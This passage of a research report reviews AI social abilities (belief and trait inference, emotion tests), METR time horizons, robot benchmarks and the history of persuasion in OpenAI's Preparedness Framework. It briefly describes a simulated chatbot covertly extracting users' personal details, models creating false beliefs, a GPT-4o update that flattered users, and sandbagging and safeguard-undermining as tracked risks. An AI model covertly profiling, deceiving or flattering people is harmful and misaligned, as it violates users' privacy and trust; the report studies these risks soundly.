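The setting, such as a hotel or a military base, affected the models' results more than the humans'. Slater and colleagues think this may mean that the models rely on word associations and lack a single general ability. Scores also differ a lot between models. On false-belief stories in one part of *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark of how models represent beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96, GPT-5 scored 89, and open models scored between 48 and 86. GPT-5 is now well behind the leading models, so these figures probably understate what the best models can do.

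### Traits

People reveal a lot about themselves in ordinary posts. In an example from Staab, Vero and colleagues' *Beyond Memorization* (2023), someone complains about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre.

Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked nine models to infer each writer's age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, relationship status and income. GPT-4 did best, with a first guess that was right 85.5 percent of the time and a correct answer among its first three guesses 95.2 percent of the time. It was most accurate on sex (98 percent) and least accurate on income (63 percent). Its 86 percent accuracy on location is more impressive than its accuracy on sex, because it had to name a place without a list of options.

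The researchers spent about 112 hours labelling the profiles by hand. They estimate that a model does the job 240 times faster and at a hundredth of the cost.

However, the "right" answers were the researchers' own judgements, since they could not ask the Reddit users. They scored only the attributes they felt reasonably sure about, which came to 1,066 of a possible 4,160 (eight for each of 520 people), or about two per person. So the result shows that GPT-4 finds nearly everything a careful human reader would find, but not that it can fill in a complete profile of anyone who posts online.

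Removing the obvious clues only partly prevents these inferences. After Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that deletes names, places, dates and numbers, GPT-4 could still identify the commenter's location 55 percent of the time. The tool worked best on comments that stated the attribute outright, where it lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points. It lowered accuracy by only eight points on the hardest comments, where the clue might be regional slang.

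They also simulated a chatbot that made friendly conversation while secretly trying to learn the user's location, age and sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who were instructed not to reveal these facts. The chatbot still guessed correctly 59 percent of the time, though real people might be more or less careful than the simulated users. Researchers have since extended attribute inference to photographs, and *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) discusses the privacy risks of AI agents.

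Attribute inference can do harm without persuading anybody, for example by helping a stalker identify an anonymous poster. GPT-4 came out six months before the first company framework, so if its skill at inference counts as harmful, no developer yet had a threshold that could have flagged it.

Personality is harder to infer than location. Researchers usually ask a model to rate someone on the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and compare the ratings with the person's own answers to a questionnaire. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites earlier studies that found correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 for Facebook posts and about 0.25 to 0.40 for other written text. A correlation of 0.3 means the model's ratings account for only about 9 percent of the variation in people's questionnaire scores. Such ratings might be useful to an advertiser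 sorting a million users, but they reveal little about any one of them. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), the Facebook results were about as good as those of older methods, and accuracy varied between demographic groups.

Models seem to infer personality better when people talk freely about themselves. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, by Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, used spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' ratings matched people's self-ratings about as closely as established benchmarks, such as ratings by others, or more closely. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* describes the models as at least as accurate as the people closest to the participants.

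Other researchers are more sceptical. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports that off-the-shelf language models did worst of the methods compared, and that customised ones did better. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) criticises earlier tests for relying largely on artificial data or on labels from crowd workers. Much of the disagreement could come from differences in the text studied, because a diary reveals more than a status update. Long conversations with a chatbot are probably closer to a diary, so the more worrying results, where models did well, would be the relevant ones for AI companies.

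### Emotions

For emotions, the most direct comparison is *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025), which gave five standard tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, around the end of 2024. One question describes an unpleasant supervisor leaving Alfonso's workplace and asks whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The intended answer is presumably relief.

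| What the test asks for | Models, average correct | People, average correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The emotion a situation would cause | 78% | 60% |
| The two emotions a character is feeling | 85% | 67% |
| The best action for someone who is upset | 78% | 52% |
| Helpful ways to think about a problem at work | 86% | 56% |
| The best response to a colleague's or client's emotion | 75% | 45% |

Overall, the models averaged 81 percent and the people 56 percent. The human scores come from the tests' original validation studies, in which most participants were students. Schlegel and colleagues later gave the tests, two of them in shortened form, to 467 other adults, who averaged 62 percent.

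The tests favour test-takers who have read a lot of psychology, because experts or psychological theories determine the correct answers. The last two tests also ask people what they would think or do, so somebody who admits to sulking after criticism loses points even if they know the better response. This may partly explain why those tests have the biggest gaps. Still, *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* reports a similar result from a different kind of test, which measures how well people describe feelings. ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard both scored 97, while French men averaged 56 and French women 59.

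Models can also write replies that seem caring. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, showed people short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by GPT-4 and one by a human. In their third experiment, which used replies from trained crisis line volunteers, 247 raters gave the AI replies an average of 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the volunteers' replies 3.47. The AI's lead was 0.83 points when raters did not know who had written each reply and 0.38 when they did.

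"More compassionate than experts" somewhat overstates this result. The experts were only five crisis volunteers, who normally help people by telephone, not in writing. Raters scored their replies no higher than those of ordinary people whom the researchers had picked for their empathy. The raters were also judging replies to other people's messages. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe another experiment in which people received replies to their own messages. The AI's replies made them feel more heard, but this advantage disappeared when they believed that an AI had written the replies.

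Nearly all of this evidence is about text. Schlegel and colleagues left out the part of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test that measures recognition of emotion from nonverbal cues. They cite a 2018 review reporting that automatic systems had matched human accuracy on video, audio and text, but note that many emotion-recognition applications are narrow. Chatbots' scores on written stories don't show that they can recognize emotion from a face or a voice. In a written story, the writer has already picked out some of the cues, for instance by mentioning that a character's heart is beating faster. The distinction also matters legally, because the European Union's limits on emotion recognition apply to biometric data such as faces and voices.

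### Are the models just matching patterns?

Sceptics think models may pass these tests by recognising familiar wording. *ToMBench* (2024) calls this the "Clever Hans" problem, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes to false-belief stories. In one, he made the bag with the misleading label transparent, so anyone could see what was inside. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 passed the original tasks but often failed the altered ones, still attributing a false belief to the character.

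Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of his 40 tasks, too few to show how often a model fails. He added that the model might have misunderstood transparency rather than belief. But his own results largely support Ullman about older models. The November 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 90 percent of Kosinski's original tasks. Its score fell to 60 percent when he revised the stories, and to 20 percent when he added versions in which the character's belief is true. GPT-4 fell only from 95 to 75 percent. Most of the older model's success was therefore an artefact of the test, unlike most of GPT-4's.

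Strachan and colleagues also tried altered stories. The GPT models did badly on them, but the 757 human participants failed on half of the alterations too. Failing an altered story is therefore weak evidence that the test-taker has no theory of mind, unless people pass the same story.

A separate worry is that the models saw the tests in training. The results hold up to this unevenly:

- Strachan and colleagues wrote new versions of the published stories, and GPT-4 did about as well on them as on the originals.
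- Kosinski's assistant wrote his stories from scratch, without knowing what he hoped to find. They still resemble classic tests, but memorised answers would not fit the true-belief versions.
- Staab and colleagues checked whether models could reproduce the Reddit comments and found nothing beyond a few common quotes and web addresses.
- The emotional-intelligence scores are the least secure, because the full questions for three of the five tests are available online and the models never took a new version.

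Some evidence suggests that the models' emotional-intelligence scores don't depend on memory alone. Their highest score, 86 percent, was on a test whose copyrighted questions Schlegel and colleagues could not reprint. ChatGPT-4 also wrote 105 new scenarios for the five tests, and raters judged 88 percent of them not very similar to any original. People found the new tests about as hard overall as the old ones. This suggests that the model can apply what it has learned about emotions to new situations, although only people took the new tests.

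Researchers now dispute what it means for a model to pass theory-of-mind tests, rather than whether it can. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), by Ullman and two colleagues, reviews evidence that models can succeed on tests designed for humans. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (2025), Pang, Pang and colleagues want researchers to rule out simpler explanations for this success, such as learned associations, as scientists who study animals try to do.

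Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked inside language models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B, and found a group of components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. These components respond to a character's outdated belief, an outdated photograph, and a similar mismatch in a task without natural language. So the model seems to solve false-belief tasks at least partly with a general mismatch detector, though it may also have machinery specific to beliefs.

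This explanation is less exotic than mind-reading, but it still involves a general mechanism rather than memorisation, so the ability could work in situations that no test covers. For a safety framework, how reliably the ability works matters more than whether it counts as "theory of mind".

### From reading people to influencing them

Psychologists distinguish recognising another person's emotion, called cognitive empathy, from sharing it, called affective empathy. Schlegel and colleagues tested only cognitive empathy, and Ovsyannikova and colleagues add that an AI can express empathy without feeling any. This lack of feeling is not reassuring, because a con artist can exploit a victim's fear without sharing it.

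Early models were poor at using their inferences about people. Strachan and colleagues mention evidence that GPT models reasoned well about beliefs but struggled to turn this into strategic decisions. Slater and colleagues measured the gap by presenting 440 false-belief problems both as questions and as goals to achieve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 355 of the questions correctly but achieved only 209 of the goals. GPT-5, the best model in the study, answered 338 questions correctly and achieved 350 goals, so it showed no such gap.

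All the models created true beliefs more easily than false ones, which Slater and colleagues consider a good sign for safety. But the difference was much smaller for GPT-5, which worries them in case someone gives such a model a deceptive goal.

The simulated characters were also unusually easy to fool, because they went wherever the model sent them and never became suspicious. The tasks measured whether a model could create a false belief, not whether it would choose to.

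This is the closest link between inference and influence, but it involves no conversation. Indirect evidence from conversations suggests that persuasion does not depend mainly on reading the listener. If it did, personal information should have helped the models in the British political experiments much more than it did.

Reading people may matter more, though, when a user is lonely, frightened or in love with the chatbot. Researchers do not seem to have tested whether models that are better at inferring beliefs or emotions are also better at persuading. Until they do, developers can't rely on a high theory-of-mind score to warn of dangerous persuasion, or on a low one to justify skipping the persuasion test.

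## Long tasks and physical work: what came later, and by how much

In 2023, when GPT-4 was matching people in debates and on false-belief stories, the best models could finish only very short tasks on their own. METR measures this autonomous work by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, it would have been five or six minutes in March 2023.

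### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR starts with well-specified tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. It pays skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking the task.

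Each model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half. METR's horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model of March 2025, were about 55 minutes at 50 percent success and 20 minutes at 80 percent, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). Those two numbers imply a β of about 1.4, which would give the model a 9 percent chance on a five-hour task.

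A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The professionals who were timed came to each task without background knowledge, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

### From one hour to 27

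| METR's figure from | Model | 50 percent time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 1 hour |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on new and harder tasks | Up to 27 hours |

The last row comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon grew from one hour to 27 in 20 months, which is one doubling every 4.2 months, though METR changed its tasks during that period. At the old seven-month pace, the horizon would have reached only about seven hours.

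The individual figures are very uncertain. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 95 percent confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval was 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Ajeya Cotra of METR in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She explains that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. By May 2026, METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

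The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, while a systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. All the growth since March 2025 has been in the harder range.

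### Long work that a computer can't mark

Nearly all of these tasks involve software. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR looked at other fields, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth in time horizons from very different starting points. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

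Models have done worse on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks that METR added in November 2026. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Still, METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

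The same pattern appears in ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of METR's 80 percent horizon with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies, and finds that the METR-style estimates are 33 and 41 times longer. Those estimates are extrapolated from other benchmark scores, not measured by METR, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But the direction of the difference agrees with METR's finding that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. "Up to 27 hours" is therefore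 a fair description of self-contained programming work, but probably a large overestimate for most other long projects.

### Robots

Physical competence is the ability to act reliably in the physical world. A robot's "policy" is the model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested ten policies on 18 tabletop tasks with real robot arms, including stacking bowls, hanging mugs and plugging in a charger. Each policy attempted each task ten times.

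The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 23 of 180 attempts, or 12.8 percent. Eleven of those successes came from two tasks, stacking bowls and standing up bottles, and it never hung the mugs or plugged in the charger. Skilled people steering the same arms by remote control succeeded every time, so the failures evidently came from the policy rather than the arms.

The policies had already trained on demonstrations of these tasks. Chen and colleagues tested unfamiliar conditions in simulation by changing the backgrounds, lighting, objects and clutter. The score of the policy with the best overall results in simulation fell from 22 out of 100 to 1.6, and π0.5's score fell from 21 to 5.8. In another simulated test, *X2Real* (2026), the success rate of the developers' own policy fell less steeply under unfamiliar conditions, from 53.9 percent to 34.3 percent.

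Some robots do much better. *WLA³* (2026) describes a policy that succeeded 81.9 percent of the time on six real-world tasks after the researchers changed the object positions, lighting or background. It too had trained on demonstrations of those tasks. In the same test, π0.5 succeeded 66.2 percent of the time, about five times its success rate in *RoboDojo*, so a robot's success rate depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the robot.

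The newest figures, from November 2026, vary just as widely. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) reports success rates for robot-control programs on layouts that were new to them, apparently in simulation. After a round of improvement, the programs poured liquid into a cup every time, fastened screws 82 percent of the time, folded clothes 59 percent, made toast 29 percent, and never put away a laptop and headphones.

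None of these tests put a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen or on an unfamiliar production line. That would presumably be harder, because in a real home the task, the objects and the lighting all change at once. On the other hand, the tests mostly cover policies that researchers can obtain, and companies may have better ones that they haven't released.

### Seeing what people see

Many robot policies build on models that take both images and text, and those models still make odd mistakes about pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions, such as how many mugs in a photograph are not steaming. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The researchers kept a group only if at least three of four people solved its original question.

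The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, but they got all four variants right four times in a row in only 86 percent of the groups, on average. Visual perception errors made up 73 percent of all wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects, both of which would matter to a robot reaching into a cupboard.

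More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55 to 98 percent on groups of mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67 to 70 percent on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions, also reports consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy.

Kelly and colleagues found that, in the larger pool of candidate questions, people did best on the visual ones and worst on the mathematical ones, while models did the reverse. This looks like Moravec's paradox, but the researchers had deliberately written questions that made models fail, so the result can't settle whether the paradox holds in general.

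The weakness is also shrinking. GPT-6.2 Astra was consistently right on 90 percent of the visual groups, against 62 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. A single person was right 91 percent of the time on the original questions that the researchers kept. The best models can no longer be said to do worse than people on this kind of visual question, although most models remain unreliable.

### The dates side by side

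The table gives the earliest date with evidence that a model matched the stated group of people. A "day-long" task is one that takes a skilled person at least eight hours.

| Ability | Human baseline | Matched by | Problem with comparing it | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion | Ordinary people in short online debates | March 2023 (GPT-4) | Measures changes of opinion, which have no pass mark | Salvi and colleagues |
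| Persuasion | Elite debaters and professional canvassers | October 2025, when the experiments began | Text only, and the AI wrote far more | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Belief inference | 1,907 people taking five kinds of test | March 2023 (GPT-4) | GPT-4 did worse on one test, faux pas | Strachan and colleagues |
| Emotion tests | Mostly students, from earlier studies | Around the end of 2024 | People and models took the tests years apart; older models might also have passed | Schlegel and colleagues |
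| Day-long software work | Skilled professionals' completion times | February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | The model succeeds only half the time, and the interval starts at 5.3 hours | Cotra |
| Physical work | Skilled operators steering the same arms | Not matched in July 2026: 12.8 percent against 100 | Tabletop tasks that the robots had trained on | Chen and colleagues |

The size of persuasion's lead over long software tasks depends heavily on the human baseline. Language models became adequate at persuasion long before they became adequate at software engineering, but they became expert at both within about a year. Nearly three years passed between GPT-4 matching ordinary people at persuasion and Claude Opus 4.6 reaching day-long software tasks. The software baseline is skilled professionals, however, so the fairer comparison is with expert persuaders. Against them, the lead shrinks to about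 four months, or eleven if the March 2025 version of GPT-4o could already have beaten the experts.

### Why the order came out this way

Models learn first from text, and people write a lot about one another. Novels, advice columns and Reddit quarrels record what one person said and how another took it, and a model can't predict such text well without keeping some track of beliefs and feelings. This probably explains why the social abilities came early. It does not explain the recent jump in software skills, because the internet already had plenty of code in 2023.

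Newer models may be learning more from their training text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses OpenAI's figures for how well 13 of its models predict code from the company's own codebase. Since February 2026, the prediction error has been falling about seven times faster than before. But the time horizon had already risen from one hour to about 12 by that month, which is more than three of the nearly five doublings, so most of the growth must have another cause.

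After the first stage of training, companies have people compare a model's replies and train the model to write the kind they prefer. A rater can tell within a minute whether a reply sounds convincing or kind, but not whether the twentieth hour of a project is going well, so this training should improve conversation well before it improves long work.

Long software tasks needed a different training signal from conversation. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and Newsroom America reports that it has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. This fits both the recent jump in long software tasks and the weaker results on evaluation design and philosophy, where a computer can't check the answers. The more general explanation is that models improve fastest where feedback is quick and plentiful, which human approval first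 provided for conversation and automatic checking later provided for software.

Feedback on physical action is slow and scarce. People don't write down how hard they grip a mug, so robots learn largely from demonstrations that people record by steering the arms. A program, by contrast, can run thousands of times in an afternoon, and a failed run breaks nothing. The jump in software fits this explanation. Simulation also makes practice easy, but the 30 policies that Chen and colleagues trained and tested in simulation still did badly. The best averaged 8.8 percent, against 76 percent for people controlling the simulated arms, so easily collected demonstrations alone have not been enough.

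### Compounding error

Long tasks also give a model more chances to fail. If a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the whole, then

P(success) = p^n.

A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has about a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps. At 99.9 percent, the chance is about 90 percent. Cutting the error rate to a tenth raises the number of steps the model can complete half the time about tenfold, from 69 to 693.

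Someone sending persuasive messages in bulk needs only one to work. If each message has a 1 percent chance of working, the chance that 100 of them all fail is again 37 percent, so at least one works 63 percent of the time. In a long project, a 1 percent chance of failure at each step is enough to make most attempts fail. Weak arguments also don't cancel strong ones, and the models in the British experiments were persuasive even when many of their claims were false. The advantage disappears for a fraud that depends on weeks of consistent lies to one victim, because that is itself a long task.

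*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines whether agents fail at a constant rate per minute of work, as they would if compounding error alone explained their failures. A constant rate implies that the 80 percent horizon is about 32 percent as long as the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this predicts an 80 percent horizon of 18 minutes, and METR's figure is 20.

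Results for single tasks fit much less well. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures had been random slips, six attempts at even odds would all have had the same result on only about 3 percent of tasks. GPT-5 evidently lacked something that particular tasks required, and being more careful at each step would not have fixed that.

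The formula also assumes that a model never repairs its mistakes. Kwa and colleagues credit the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability, adapting to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. A model that makes an error in 1 percent of steps but fixes nine out of ten of those errors does as well as one that is 99.9 percent reliable. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which early errors made later ones more likely in models that answered without reasoning first, while a reasoning model, Qwen3, stayed fairly accurate even at its hundredth turn. Compounding error therefore helps explain why models were late to manage long software tasks, and their ability to notice and fix mistakes helps explain why they then improved so fast.

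Compounding error is probably not the main problem for robots, although a mistake such as dropping a glass is harder to undo than a failed software test. In the simulated part of *RoboDojo*, most of the leading policies did better on long sequences of actions than on short tasks that needed precision. Robots still fail at single steps, which a lack of practice explains better than compounding error does.

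### How much of the inversion remains

For software, little of the gap between persuasion and long tasks remains. A framework that added safeguards against persuasion only once models could do a day's programming would have gone without them for nearly three years, counting from GPT-4, but models had met that condition by February 2026. Kinniment and colleagues report that models now usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

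Models' ability to do long work that needs judgment still lags behind their ability to persuade, and nobody has measured well by how much. Tests by METR and Epoch AI both show models falling short of people at such work. METR's tests also show models improving, and the shortfall could close as fast as the one in software did.

The inversion persists for physical work. Models beat champion debaters in text while the best robot policy in *RoboDojo* failed nearly nine times out of ten at tasks it had trained for. If a safeguard against manipulation were required only once robots became competent, it would still not be required. Few developers would set that condition on purpose, but a threshold for general "human-level" ability could have the same effect if it counted physical work.

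## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: persuasion tracked, then removed

OpenAI's first framework had thresholds for persuasion. The company published persuasion ratings for its models in 2024 and early 2025, then removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. A year later, new laws led it to list "harmful manipulation" as a risk in a separate document, but that document sets no thresholds for it.

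### Four categories and four levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Model autonomy meant the ability to act, acquire resources and do AI research without much human help. OpenAI would rate the model's risk in each category as Low, Medium, High or Critical, both with and without safeguards.

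OpenAI could release a model only if, with safeguards in place, it rated Medium or lower in every category. It could keep developing the model only if those ratings were all High or lower. If a model reached High in any category without safeguards, OpenAI also had to tighten security to prevent the model from being stolen.

In the 2023 version, one category was enough to trigger these rules because, as OpenAI explained, abilities in different domains do not necessarily improve at the same rate. The framework still depended on setting the persuasion thresholds at the right level.

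OpenAI defined persuasive ability by the kind of human persuasion that a model could make almost free.

| Level | The model persuades as well as | OpenAI's concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | An op-ed in a reputable news source, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Cheap labour for biased journalism, election campaigns and scams |
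| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Nobody: it can get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

The step from Medium to High is very large. The best models now beat world champion debaters and professional canvassers in text, which puts them well above a randomly chosen person. But they are not clearly country-wide change agents, a term that presumably means something like the leader of a national movement. Such a leader also has a reputation, an organisation and an audience of millions, and researchers can hardly compare a chatbot with a national movement as they can with a canvasser.

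OpenAI illustrated its procedure with an imaginary model that reaches High in persuasion. The testing team reports the rating, and the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company, reviews the evidence. OpenAI withholds the model until safeguards lower its rating to Medium, and protects it from likely thieves, including foreign disinformation groups. Leadership makes the decision, the board can overrule it, and an outside auditor checks the result before release.

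The example does not specify which safeguards would lower a model's persuasion rating from High to Medium. A model can refuse to discuss weapons chemistry, but persuasion is not confined to a subject it could refuse to discuss. In the British political experiments, models were most persuasive when instructed simply to give people facts and evidence.

### Persuasion reached Medium first

OpenAI reports its safety tests in the system cards that accompany its major models. These are the ratings before safeguards from the main cards of the period.

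| Model | Date of card | Persuasion | CBRN | Model autonomy | Cybersecurity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| o1-preview and o1 | September and December 2024 | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |

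Persuasion reached Medium first, but CBRN followed a month later, and all four categories had reached Medium within about six months. Persuasion's real lead was probably longer, since GPT-4o was already rated Medium in the earliest of these cards and they therefore cannot show when persuasion first reached that level. GPT-4's results in debates against people suggest that it would have qualified for Medium in March 2023.

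OpenAI called GPT-4o's Medium rating for persuasion borderline. OpenAI had compared the model's political articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The model's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall, but they did better in three of 12 comparisons. GPT-4o's voice was less persuasive than a human's: its audio clips had 78 percent of the human effect, and its conversations had 65 percent.

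OpenAI tested o1's persuasiveness on posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Raters scored how persuasive replies by o1 and by people seemed, and an o1 reply had roughly an 80 to 90 percent chance of scoring higher than a human one. The raters did not report whether the replies changed their own minds. In other tests, o1 tried to talk another AI model into handing over money or saying a secret word, so those results are weak evidence of how well it persuades people.

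The ratings had no practical consequences. OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium overall, and the rules allowed the release of any model rated Medium or lower. In the uncovered-period formula, T for persuasion was the date a model would reach High, and no model ever did. If a model is already harmful when it persuades as well as an ordinary person at almost no cost, the threshold was too high from the start.

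### The April 2025 revision

In an update for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) still listed persuasion among its categories and said a revision was coming. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), followed on 15 April. It tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which had been part of model autonomy. It also drops the Low and Medium levels, because OpenAI had not used them in carrying out its preparedness work.

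OpenAI now tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the ability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** a plausible scenario leads to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
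4. **Net new:** nobody could have brought about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those resources using the tools of 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent or repair it.

Abilities that fall short of these criteria but could still contribute to severe harm can become Research Categories, for which OpenAI promises to develop better scenarios and tests. The five Research Categories, which do not include persuasion, are long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, nuclear and radiological threats, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

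Parts of the old category survived. In 2023, OpenAI counted deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) as persuasion. Deception is now part of undermining safeguards. Social engineering appears under long-range autonomy, as something a model might do during a long attack it carries out alone. OpenAI requires extra safeguards work on long-range autonomy only if the model has also reached High or Critical in a tracked category.

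This rule is a real example of a bundled trigger. It requires no extra safeguards for a model that is excellent at tricking people but mediocre at hacking and biology. The 2023 version would have rated the model's persuasion ability separately.

OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside the framework in several ways:

- Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, forbids using them to manipulate political views.
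- Its usage policies forbid political campaigning and lobbying.
- Its investigators look for misuse, including influence operations, and shut it down.
- It studies how its models persuade people and affect their emotional well-being.
- It supports technical standards and state laws on marking where content came from.

The political rules have a clear advantage over a threshold because they apply from the day a model comes out, however persuasive it is, without a test having to detect anything first. But they do not cover much of what earlier experiments found. A chatbot that steers shoppers toward sponsored books is not campaigning, and neither was the GPT-4o update that flattered users later that same month. Labels showing where content came from suit faked images and video better than a conversation with someone who already knows they are talking to a machine.

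Unlike a High rating, none of these measures commits OpenAI to delaying a model. The revision therefore removed a promise about future models, along with the regular ratings that would have shown when the promise applied, though it removed no safeguard that was in force.

### Persuasion against the five criteria

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not name the ones they fail.

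Plausible paths to severe harm are easy to describe. In 2023, OpenAI worried that a model could extract secrets or help someone control a state. Fraud on a huge scale is a more mundane path.

The measurement criterion is harder to meet because it requires tests that closely track severe harm. Researchers can measure a change of opinion quite precisely, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinion tests don't even predict how well a model gets people to sign petitions, so they can hardly predict severe harm. Persuasion fails this criterion for now, although better tests might change that.

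Whether the harm could be severe depends on the definition. A rigged election would gravely harm a democracy, but it wouldn't count under OpenAI's definition unless it led to thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Fraud could qualify only with a very large number of victims. If each lost $10,000, it would take 20 million of them to reach $200 billion. But OpenAI tracked persuasion in 2023 under a similar definition of catastrophe, which required hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the severe harm or death of "many individuals", so severity alone doesn't explain the removal.

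Persuasion meets the novelty criterion better than it meets the others. The criterion also covers outcomes that are new in scale or cost, so persuasion can qualify even though propaganda and confidence tricks are ancient. In 2021, nobody could hold a million separate conversations as skillfully as a professional canvasser for almost no money.

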